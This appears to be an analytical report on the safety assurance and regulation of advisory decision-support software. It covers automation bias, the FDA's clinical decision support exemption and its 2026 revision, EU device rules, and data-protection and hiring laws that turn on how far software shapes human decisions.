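# Assurance of advisory decision-support tools that shape the judgement they support

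## What advisory tools are and why their safety is hard to establish

An advisory tool is a system, nearly always software, that gives a score, ranking, alert, summary or recommendation to the person making a decision. Radiologists use such tools to find suspicious areas on breast X-rays, benefits caseworkers use them to work out whether an applicant qualifies, and pilots use them to diagnose faults in flight. The professional may follow the advice or ignore it. That freedom is the usual reason for letting people use many of these tools without a regulator's permission. It also makes the tools' safety hard to establish, because the harm a tool does depends on what people do with its output.

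Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes a laboratory analyser, which supplies a value for the clinician to interpret, from decision-support software, which supplies the interpretation itself. A thermometer informs decisions but isn't an advisory tool in this sense, because it leaves the interpretation to the user. The distinction is blurry in places, since a monitor that beeps at low oxygen already relies on someone's view of what counts as low, but it separates most cases well enough.

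At the other end are systems that make the decision themselves. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* gives the example of IDx-DR, an American system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. A general practitioner can refer a patient on its positive finding without interpreting the retinal photograph. Between the extremes, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes partly automated systems, which make the medical decision but call for human input in some cases. A workable test is whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it or needs a positive instruction from a person, which is one of the questions Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) put to designers in *Humanwashing*. A tool that needs the instruction is advisory.

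### One patient, from input to outcome

A hypothetical hospital runs a deterioration score on its surgical wards. The software gives each patient a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the estimated chance of a collapse within the next day. When a score reaches 60, the patient's name turns red on the ward screen and the duty doctor's phone buzzes. One of the patients is a 71-year-old man who had bowel surgery two days ago and is in the first hours of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

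The software starts from the electronic record, which holds his pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and blood tests. A hurried nurse has copied the breathing rate forward from the previous round, so the record shows 16 breaths a minute while the man is taking 26. The software works as designed, but the score will be wrong. The same kind of failure can happen in a benefits office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traces one through Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers: a check against government databases fails, the caseworker doesn't notice, and a citizen loses benefits they are entitled to.

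The model produces a score of 48 from the faulty record, but would have produced 67 with the true breathing rate. A model can also go wrong on perfect inputs if its developers trained it to predict something slightly different from what its users care about. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that picked out American patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm picked out too few Black patients even though it predicted spending accurately.

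The ward screen shows nothing for scores below 60, so 48 looks the same as 5, and the doctor can't see that the man's score has risen from 20 at breakfast to 48. Somebody chose that threshold, trading missed patients against false alarms, and somebody also chose to hide the scores below it. The absence of an alert is in effect advice too, since staff can easily take it to mean that nothing needs doing.

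The doctor has thirty patients and starts with the red names. When she reaches the man she finds him tired and a little warm, which two days after surgery could mean very little. On a ward without the score she might have counted his breaths. She doesn't, and writes "stable, continue". (She could have erred in other ways. A falsely high score might have led her to treat a healthy patient, and a week of false alarms might have led her to dismiss a correct one.)

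Her note now records that a qualified person agreed with the software. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with safety-critical engineering, warns that recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted output is correct. An auditor who judged the score by how often doctors agreed with it would count this case as a success.

By morning the man is in intensive care. That outcome alone doesn't reveal the role of the copied breathing rate, the threshold or the doctor's hurried examination. Good outcomes are no easier to interpret. If the score had reached 67 and the doctor had given antibiotics in time, he might have stayed on the ward, and the alert would have looked like a false alarm on paper. Real reports show that chains of events like this can end in harm. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports about medical devices that use machine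 learning, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. We can't work out from those figures how often harm happens, because nobody knows how many times the devices were used.

### Approval, assurance and the assurance case

Many advisory tools can be sold and used without formal approval from a regulator or certifying body. In the United States, for instance, a 2016 law removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) by the FDA, the American regulator. The invented deterioration score might well not qualify for this exemption, because the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions more strictly, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

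Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a tool is acceptably safe and sound for a stated use. A tool can have excellent evidence even if it is exempt, and approval does not guarantee that outsiders can see much evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment results for 71.8% of the devices it examined. Some of those manufacturers may have assessed safety without reporting the results, but a hospital cannot base its confidence on evidence it cannot inspect.

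An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. For the deterioration score, the claim might be that, on adult surgical wards where nurses take fresh observations every four hours, doctors who see the score miss fewer deteriorating patients than doctors who don't. A trial involving doctors could support this claim. The copied breathing rate would breach the condition that observations are fresh, so a reader could see that the claim no longer covers that ward. Because the claim is about doctors using the score, a study showing that the score ranks patients correctly would be part of the evidence but would not be enough on its own.

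### Automation bias

Psychologists working with NASA in the 1990s gave the study of this problem much of its vocabulary. The aviation industry had automated flight systems largely to reduce human error, but Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to the agency, describes the possibility that the aids might remove some errors and create new kinds. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants, can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a pilot obeys a false warning although the instruments contradict it. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when the doctor did not count the man's breaths.

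In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots flight scenarios that allowed for both omission and commission errors. They attributed these errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

People can make commission errors without being biased, though. Someone who follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100, and has no better information, will occasionally follow it into a mistake despite reasoning well. In Skitka's laboratory study, 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was fallible but the gauges were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges was giving it too much weight. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. They also missed 2.44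 of the six events it failed to announce, against 0.18 for the students without an aid. Yet across all 100 events the aided students did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to a cockpit or a ward, because the participants were students rather than professionals and an aid that fails on 12 events in 100 is a poor one. The study still shows that the same aid can improve overall performance and produce errors that people working alone hardly ever make.

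Researchers use the term "automation bias" in different ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stays close to the psychological meaning, which is over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Gadala (2017), in *Automation bias*, applies the term more broadly to the introduction of any decision error that people would not make without the tool, whatever the cause. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People’s Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, object that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because an organisation that blames its users' attitude may order training that leaves other causes untouched. In the ward example, retraining the doctor would not fix a screen that hides a rising score.

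### The discretion argument

Makers of advisory tools often point to the user as the safeguard. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that screens for diabetes risk. Each of its reports must carry the words "for clinical reference only", and medical professionals make the final judgement. Users can see it the same way. A software engineer interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) said, "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine."

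The discretion argument is that an advisory tool's errors do little harm because a competent user is free to reject them. It has four premises.

1. The user forms an independent view of the case.
2. The user can detect wrong advice.
3. The user is free to reject it.
4. The user answers for the result.

The first three describe how a user would catch an error. The fourth supplies the motive for trying.

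An independent view is plausible because professionals have training and usually know things the software doesn't. The doctor can see the man's face and ask him how he feels. How independent her view is depends partly on the order of work. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) compares two procedures for using software that marks features on breast X-rays. The radiologist can read the films before looking at the marks, which protects the independent view, or look at both together, which is quicker. The paper notes that even where the rules require the first procedure, a radiologist may slip into the second, perhaps unconsciously.

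They also make a less obvious point. A user with a wholly independent view may still miss the same cases as the tool. The chance that both miss a case is

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(user misses) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Say that, of 100 deteriorating patients, the score would miss 10 and an unaided doctor 20. With a covariance of zero, both would miss 2. If the same quiet, untypical patients defeat the software and the doctor, the number could be as high as 10, and the doctor's second look would then have rescued nobody whom the score missed.

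Users can sometimes tell quite easily when the advice is wrong. A dermatologist, for example, can compare a photograph of a mole with the software's verdict on it. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists, among the conditions for the American exemption, that the maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. But some faults don't show in any single case. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, which doesn't let anyone judge how a model performs across a population. In the Avola case, the obstacle is the user's attitude, because a caseworker may assume that software that "implements the law" has no data errors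 to look for.

Freedom to reject seems the safest of the four, since it is almost part of the definition. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has a level named "Advisory", at which the clinician approves or rejects each output and the software cannot execute anything. Even when users are formally free to reject advice, however, doing so can take more effort than accepting it. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated workplace for psychologists, confirming the software's recommendation takes a single click, while an override (a decision by the user that departs from the advice) also needs a short attestation. The designers wanted to dampen impulsive changes. The nudge is mild, and defensible if the software is usually right, but it makes disagreement more laborious even when the software is wrong.

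Law and professional custom support the last premise. Clinicians stay accountable for diagnoses and treatments whatever the software contributes, according to Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making*, and people who will have to defend a decision have reason to check it. It is less clear that accountability leads them to question the software when they should. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. A doctor who thinks the second is more likely to lead to a complaint has a motive to follow the software's recommendation.

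Each premise is plausible, but each describes something that the tool, or the way a hospital installs it, can alter. The central difficulty is that regulators and buyers excuse the tool from scrutiny because of the user's judgement, which the tool may change. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that an operator can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes it by redistributing attention and confidence. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the possibility that the person in charge gradually becomes less able to act as a real check. *DIASENTINEL* concedes that automated tools may weaken users' independent judgement, and its remedy is to leave the decision with those users.

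A safety argument for the score must establish assisted performance, which is how often the doctor's final decision is right when the score is available. The usual evidence doesn't establish this. A hospital knows that its doctors are competent because they passed examinations and have practised for years, mostly without the score. It may also know the score's standalone performance, which is how often the output is right when measured without a user. Assisted performance can't be worked out from these two. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. The trial was small, with fifty physicians and six cases, but nobody could have predicted the 76% from the other two figures.

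Wilson and colleagues quote a sharper criticism from Green, who argues that policies of human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that such policies help to legitimise flawed algorithms. This claim is stronger than the evidence above supports, since that evidence includes an aid that helped its users overall. The criticism applies most strongly where the user's presence is also the reason that nobody has to measure assisted performance before the tool goes into use.

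## Why advisory software often needs no product approval

The American exemption of 2016, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (text on GovInfo), puts a version of the discretion argument into law. It lets a company sell qualifying software without seeking the FDA's permission. The test applies to each function separately, so one program can contain an exempt function that looks up treatment guidelines and a regulated function that reads scans.

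### The American exemption, criterion by criterion

A function must meet four criteria to qualify, which the statute states briefly. The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets them in guidance that isn't legally binding and was last updated on 29 January 2026.

Under Criterion 1, the maker must not intend the function to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The FDA counts repeated or near-continuous measurements as a pattern. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is therefore acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not, though the agency admits that there is a continuum between the two. Software may work from a radiologist's written report on a scan but not from the scan itself. The criterion has little to do with how easily a user can check the output.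 Software that reads scans is a device even though a radiologist can look at the same scan, while a statistical model may be exempt even though hardly any doctor can redo its arithmetic in her head.

Under criterion 2, the function must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from general material such as clinical guidelines. The FDA's earlier guidance (2022) limited patient information to the kind that clinicians normally exchange in conversation. The FDA now also accepts other patient information if textbooks, guidelines or similar sources support its relevance to care.

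Criterion 3 requires the function to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Vaccination reminders and ranked lists of treatments qualify, but software that advises patients directly doesn't. The FDA interprets the criterion as excluding software that issues a specific output or directive, because it considers such software to be directing the professional's judgement rather than supporting it.

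Criterion 4 is the discretion argument in legal form. The maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA suggests meeting this criterion by using the software or its labelling to name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It also suggests that the output identify missing or corrupted data for the patient. The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review.

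The hypothetical deterioration score would fail on that last point. Its inputs might pass, since the FDA says routine vital signs from separate encounters generally don't form a pattern. But the FDA lists sepsis alarms and deterioration alerts among the functions that remain devices.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA has changed how it interprets the exemption, although the wording has stayed the same since 2016. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes how the 2022 guidance narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft. The FDA loosened its interpretation on 6 January 2026, without first inviting public comment, and reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January.

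| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA won't enforce the law if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a particular disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA dropped this statement and lists some risk scores among the products it will leave alone |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, although several of the FDA's examples still cite criterion 3 as well |
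| Automation bias | Appears under criterion 3, with single outputs and urgency as causes | Appears under criterion 4, with urgency as the only cause |

The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Covington notes that the 2022 approach seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one made sense. The extra options don't help a doctor and could distract her. The FDA responded with "enforcement discretion", under which the software is still legally a device but the agency chooses not to apply the requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that this has the same effect for developers as an exemption, while the FDA remains free to change its mind. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", which doesn't quite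 match what the FDA wrote.

The FDA has not explained how to establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. In practice, the maker will judge this first, when it designs the product. If it judges wrongly, the doctor sees one recommendation, with no alternatives on the screen to prompt them to reconsider.

The FDA's January guidance still describes automation bias, now under criterion 4, as Cooley reports. The FDA adds there that it considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether a professional can review the advice independently. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) instead reports that the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and concludes that more software can now escape device status. The criterion 4 passage was there before the guidance was reissued, since Gonzalez and Newberger quoted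 part of it on 8 January.

Sheppard Mullin's reading still has some merit. In 2022 the FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single output, because the user is more likely to accept it without considering other information. This was the FDA's psychological reason for treating software that gives a single recommendation as a device. The FDA dropped the sentence from the new guidance without offering evidence that the reason was mistaken.

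The treatment of urgent decisions has changed much less. The guidance moved time-criticality from criterion 3 to criterion 4, but Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes no practical difference, since a function that fails any one criterion is a device. The 6 January version still said in one place that time-critical software fails criterion 3, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA's revision history for 29 January lists a "minor correction" that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making, probably the same one.

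### A long-term risk and an imminent one

The FDA illustrates the test with two nearly identical tools. The first predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a laboratory test for a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The second works the same way but predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The long-term tool uses ordinary measurements and a finished laboratory result, so it meets criteria 1 and 2. Its output is a risk score, which in 2022 would have failed criterion 3 and made the tool a regulated device. The FDA now includes the tool among the single-recommendation products it chooses not to oversee, as long as the tool meets the other criteria. The maker must therefore still give professionals enough information to review the basis for the score. If the maker added genetic data with no established relevance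 to the recommendation, the FDA would again want to oversee the tool.

The 24-hour tool would still be a device on which the FDA intends to focus its oversight, even if it used the same inputs and gave the professional the same explanation. This is presumably because a doctor who learns that her patient may have a heart attack within a day has little time to examine the reasoning.

The boundary between them is unclear, as Gonzalez and Newberger complain. The FDA's other examples narrow the gap somewhat. The agency exercises enforcement discretion for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not for software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The maker of a product that predicts risk two weeks ahead has to guess whether enforcement discretion applies.

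The length of a forecast is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for the time available to check it. A general practitioner may read a ten-year risk score and decide about statins in the same short appointment, with no more time to check the score than a hospital doctor has to check an alert. Errors in the long-term score also take longer to notice. Staff will notice within weeks if a 24-hour tool keeps predicting heart attacks that don't happen, but a ten-year score that is too low for one group of patients could go unnoticed for a decade. The case for lighter treatment of the long-term tool rests on users having the chance to review its advice, and it is weaker if they can't learn from experience when that advice is poor.

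### The European approach

European law gives the professional's discretion much less weight. In December 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on prescribing software in the Snitem case (C-329/16). Philips sold a program that helped doctors prescribe drugs in intensive care and anaesthesia. France required a national certificate for such programs. Philips and Snitem, the French trade association for medical technology, argued that the program was already a medical device with the European CE mark, so France could not demand another certificate.

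The court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. This applies even if the software does not act in or on the human body, and even if a doctor decides what to prescribe. Software that only stores or transmits data is not a device. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA lists notifications of drug interactions and allergies among its examples of functions that can be exempt.

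The judgment interpreted an older directive, which the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has replaced. Rule 11 of that regulation, as adopted, classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. For any of these classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Makers of most class I products declare conformity themselves.

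Both cardiovascular tools would therefore need a certificate in Europe. Rule 11 applies to them even though the doctor is free to disagree with their output. The long-term score would be in class IIa or higher, and the 24-hour tool could well be in class III, since a wrong decision about an imminent heart attack can kill. The EU AI Act adds further duties for some of these products.

A certificate still doesn't guarantee that anyone has measured how well doctors perform with the software. The regulation requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to present clinical evidence, but that evidence need not come from a trial comparing doctors with and without the software. Both systems also depend on the product's intended purpose, as stated by its maker, so a maker can sometimes change its obligations by describing the same program differently. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be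 Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns investors that a single marketing claim can change the American analysis even if the technology stays the same.

### Routes out of approval in other sectors

Outside medicine, advisory tools often avoid product approval because the authorities look at something other than the tool.

Before take-off, pilots use performance calculators, usually on a laptop or tablet, to turn the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather into take-off speeds and a thrust setting. If the calculator runs on a portable device, the airline has to satisfy its national aviation authority that it has suitable procedures and training for using it. Authorities generally don't certify such a calculator as part of the aircraft.

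On 20 March 2009, Emirates flight 407 was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. The first officer typed a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into the calculator instead of 362.9. The calculator correctly worked out the speeds and reduced thrust for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The Airbus A340 accelerated too slowly and its tail struck the ground. The captain applied full thrust, and the aircraft hit a light and an antenna beyond the runway before climbing away. It returned to Melbourne and nobody was hurt.

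The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew's cross-checks, which should have caught the wrong weight, failed partly because of distractions. The pilots were also used to flying different aircraft at widely varying weights, so they had no firm sense of what the speeds should be. They had training, authority to reject the figures and a strong personal interest in getting them right. The crew still missed the error, even though two premises of the discretion argument held as well as they ever could.

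Overseeing the operator can be as effective as approving the product. A certificate for the calculator might have changed nothing, because the calculator worked as its designers intended. An authority that examines the airline can ask who enters the weight, who checks it and against which document. European rules now require an airline to assess the risks of such software before using it, and to assess the interface against human-factors principles. These rules require more attention to the user than the FDA does for an exempt medical tool.

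In factories and chemical plants, whether advisory software needs approval can also depend on functional-safety standards. The general international standard, IEC 61508, bases its requirements on how much risk reduction the designers claim for a function. At safety integrity level 1, a function that operates only on demand fails between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed. At each higher level, up to 4, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of ten and the requirements for developers become stricter. If the designers claim no risk reduction for an advisory tool, it gets no safety integrity level, and the standard's requirements for safety software do not apply to it.

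This makes sense while the protections that do receive credit work independently of the tool. Imagine a vessel in which the pressure would reach a dangerous level once every ten years. An automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and an operator watching the gauges fails one time in ten. The expected frequency of a rupture is

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years, which the owner considers tolerable. The owner then installs software that predicts pressure problems and advises the operator, and claims nothing for it. Over time the operator stops watching the gauges and waits for the software's warning. If he now fails one time in two, the frequency rises to 0.0005 per year, or once in 2,000 years. The tool has made a rupture five times as likely although no one relied on it in the calculation. A good hazard analysis could catch this, because IEC 61508 tells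 analysts to consider human factors, but the tool's own classification wouldn't prompt them to look.

Military targeting aids raise a similar question under the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't define these terms, and lawyers dispute whether they cover software that ranks possible targets for an officer who decides what to attack.

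On a narrow reading, the legal duty to review new weapons does not cover advisory software. The software itself injures nobody, armies have always bought maps and databases without a weapons review, and the officer has a separate legal duty to verify targets and take precautions. The broad reading relies on the words "means or method", which must add something to "weapon". A tool that influences whom an army attacks is plausibly part of its method of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews supports a wide scope that includes how forces will use a weapon. The narrow reading is convincing for a general intelligence database, but much less so for software that nominates particular people or buildings faster than officers can examine them, because that speed makes it harder for officers to verify targets. A state can avoid part of the dispute by reviewing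 the software together with the weapons it directs.

### The case for leaving advisory tools alone

Doctors consult textbooks, guidelines and colleagues without a regulator approving each source, and a program that finds the right page of a guideline does much the same job more quickly. If every such program needed approval, the FDA would in effect be deciding what a qualified professional may read. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports a related complaint about the 2022 guidance from the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson, who argued that its limit on time-critical software isn't in the statute and hampers physicians as well as developers. He is right that the statute doesn't mention urgency, but the FDA's inference is still a natural one, because a right to review advice is of little use to someone with no time to review it.

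Approval also takes time and money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, who stand to gain from lighter rules, but whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. Suppose a program for checking drug interactions would prevent one serious reaction a month in a large hospital. If approval took eighteen months, patients there would have eighteen serious reactions that the program would have prevented. Guidelines also change, and a developer that needed permission for each update might leave old advice in place for longer.

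Critics can fairly add that the FDA has published little support for its limits. Cooley notes that the agency's only citation for automation bias is an aerospace paper from 2004. That is a poor basis for a rule about hospitals in 2026, although the effect may still occur there. Approval doesn't guarantee good evidence either, since many cleared devices have no published safety assessment.

These arguments are strongest for tools that retrieve information a professional could find and judge for herself, such as whether two drugs interact, and weaker for risk scores. A doctor who reads that a patient has a 12% risk can see the inputs and a description of the model, but has no practical way to find out whether the number should have been 20%.

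### What makers don't have to show

Criterion 4 of the exemption requires that the maker intend to enable independent review by professionals, but it does not require them to carry out that review or succeed at it. The maker is also the first to assess whether its product qualifies, so an exempt tool can reach hospitals before anyone at the FDA has looked at it.

The FDA's worked examples show what meeting criterion 4 involves. One device recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA says it fails because the maker hasn't adequately disclosed the inputs, the details of the data or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. Another device ranks treatments for depression. It fails because users can't see the full reports of the studies behind the ranking, or which studies best match the patient. In both cases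 the maker could fix the problem by supplying more information. Neither result depends on whether clinicians read that information, or on what they do when the recommendation is wrong.

One example that passes is a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure. The FDA accepts it partly because it expects the intended health care professional to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the list. The maker doesn't have to test that expectation by observing a working day in a clinic.

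Disclosing more can also fail to help doctors check the output. The FDA wants the output to flag missing or corrupted inputs, which would help with an empty field but not with the copied breathing rate on the hypothetical ward, because 16 breaths a minute is an ordinary value. The agency's new advice also says to avoid information overload. A doctor with thirty patients won't read a long account of validation studies for each score, but a shorter account gives her less to check the score against.

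One provision of the guidance could fill this gap. The FDA says that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to find out whether they have met criterion 4, but it doesn't specify the cases or the test. A developer could satisfy itself by asking clinicians whether they understood the explanation, which is easier than giving them some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

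The Secretary of Health and Human Services can still bring exempt software back under device law after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The statute in GovInfo requires a proposed order, published evidence and at least 30 days for comment. The Secretary must consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software did not perform as intended, and whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review its basis. Neither consideration covers the case in which the software performs as intended and busy professionals could review its basis but don't. Using the power also depends on someone collecting evidence of harm, which is difficult when records contain only the doctor's decision.

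The Secretary's power to reverse an exclusion doesn't extend to software for administrative support, which the same part of the statute excludes separately. This category includes population health management and the prediction of future costs from insurance claims. An algorithm that selects patients for extra care by predicting their spending, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited, could plausibly fall within it.

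Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who welcomed parts of the January revision, think the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. Even so, they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they single out risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

The FDA seems less confident in users' judgement when it discusses products it regulates. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the agency suggests that there may be a continuum between information and direction, and asks whether generalists using a tool face different risks from specialists, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also accepts that some users might be unable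 to identify incorrect outputs and may rely on them to their detriment. The same could be true of an exempt tool's users. However, the discussion paper is about medical devices, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA to keep the new framework from reaching software outside the legal definition of a device.

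## How laws measure a tool's influence on a decision

The FDA exemption depends on whether a professional could review the software's advice. The scope of laws on data protection, hiring and government use of AI more often depends on how much the software contributes to a decision. The narrowest laws cover only decisions that a machine makes alone, and the widest cover any system that assists an official.

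An invented tool makes these laws easier to compare. A benefits office receives 400 claims a week and has the staff to investigate 20. Every Monday, software ranks the claims from most to least likely to be fraudulent, using each claimant's income, household, address history and past claims. An official looks at the ranking and chooses which claims to investigate. An investigation delays payment by about six weeks, after which the official decides whether to pay. In a typical week, 18 of the 20 claims she investigates come from the software's top 20.

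The official, not the software, decides whether to refuse someone, and she bases that decision mostly on bank statements and interviews. But she relies mostly on the software's ranking when choosing whom to investigate. The same legal test can therefore give different answers depending on which of her decisions a lawyer applies it to.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the organisation must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

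Under guidance that European data-protection authorities revised in February 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person only clicks "approve". To take the decision outside Article 22, that person must have the authority and competence to change it. The benefits official probably meets that standard, however strongly the ranking influences her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023, in the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

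The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

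After SCHUFA, a human signature at the end of the process no longer settles whether a decision was automated. The court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on the score. It is enough that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases, but it is unclear from the judgment whether a lender who overrules the score one time in five still draws strongly on it. If a contractor supplied the benefits office with its ranking, a claimant could cite the 18 investigations out of 20 as evidence of strong reliance. She would also have to show that a six-week delay affects her as significantly as a refusal would, which is plausible if she needs the money for rent.

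The United Kingdom has kept a narrower test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required organisations that make significant decisions in this way to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. British courts needn't follow SCHUFA, because the judgment came after the UK left the EU's legal order.

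The British statute requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This helps the claimant a little, but the statute doesn't specify what an official must do with a ranking for her involvement to be meaningful. Separately from Article 22C, public authorities have a common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, which Huq thinks should extend to a tool's reliability.

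### Tests based on the weight of the output

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

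The city's rules give "substantially assist or replace" a much narrower meaning than its ordinary one. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives the score slightly less weight than the interview can therefore fall outside the law.

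Stated weights are a poor guide to influence. Suppose an employer gives the interview a weight of 60% and the software's score a weight of 40%, both on a scale of 1 to 10. The interviewers give everyone a 7 or an 8, while the software uses the whole scale. The interview can then shift a candidate's total by at most 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, while the software can shift it by up to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points. The software largely determines who gets the job, although its stated weight is lower.

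The test for American federal agencies leaves more room for interpretation. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the federal government, issued memorandum M-25-21. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies using such AI must carry out an impact assessment, train staff and give affected people a way to appeal, among other safeguards, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these.

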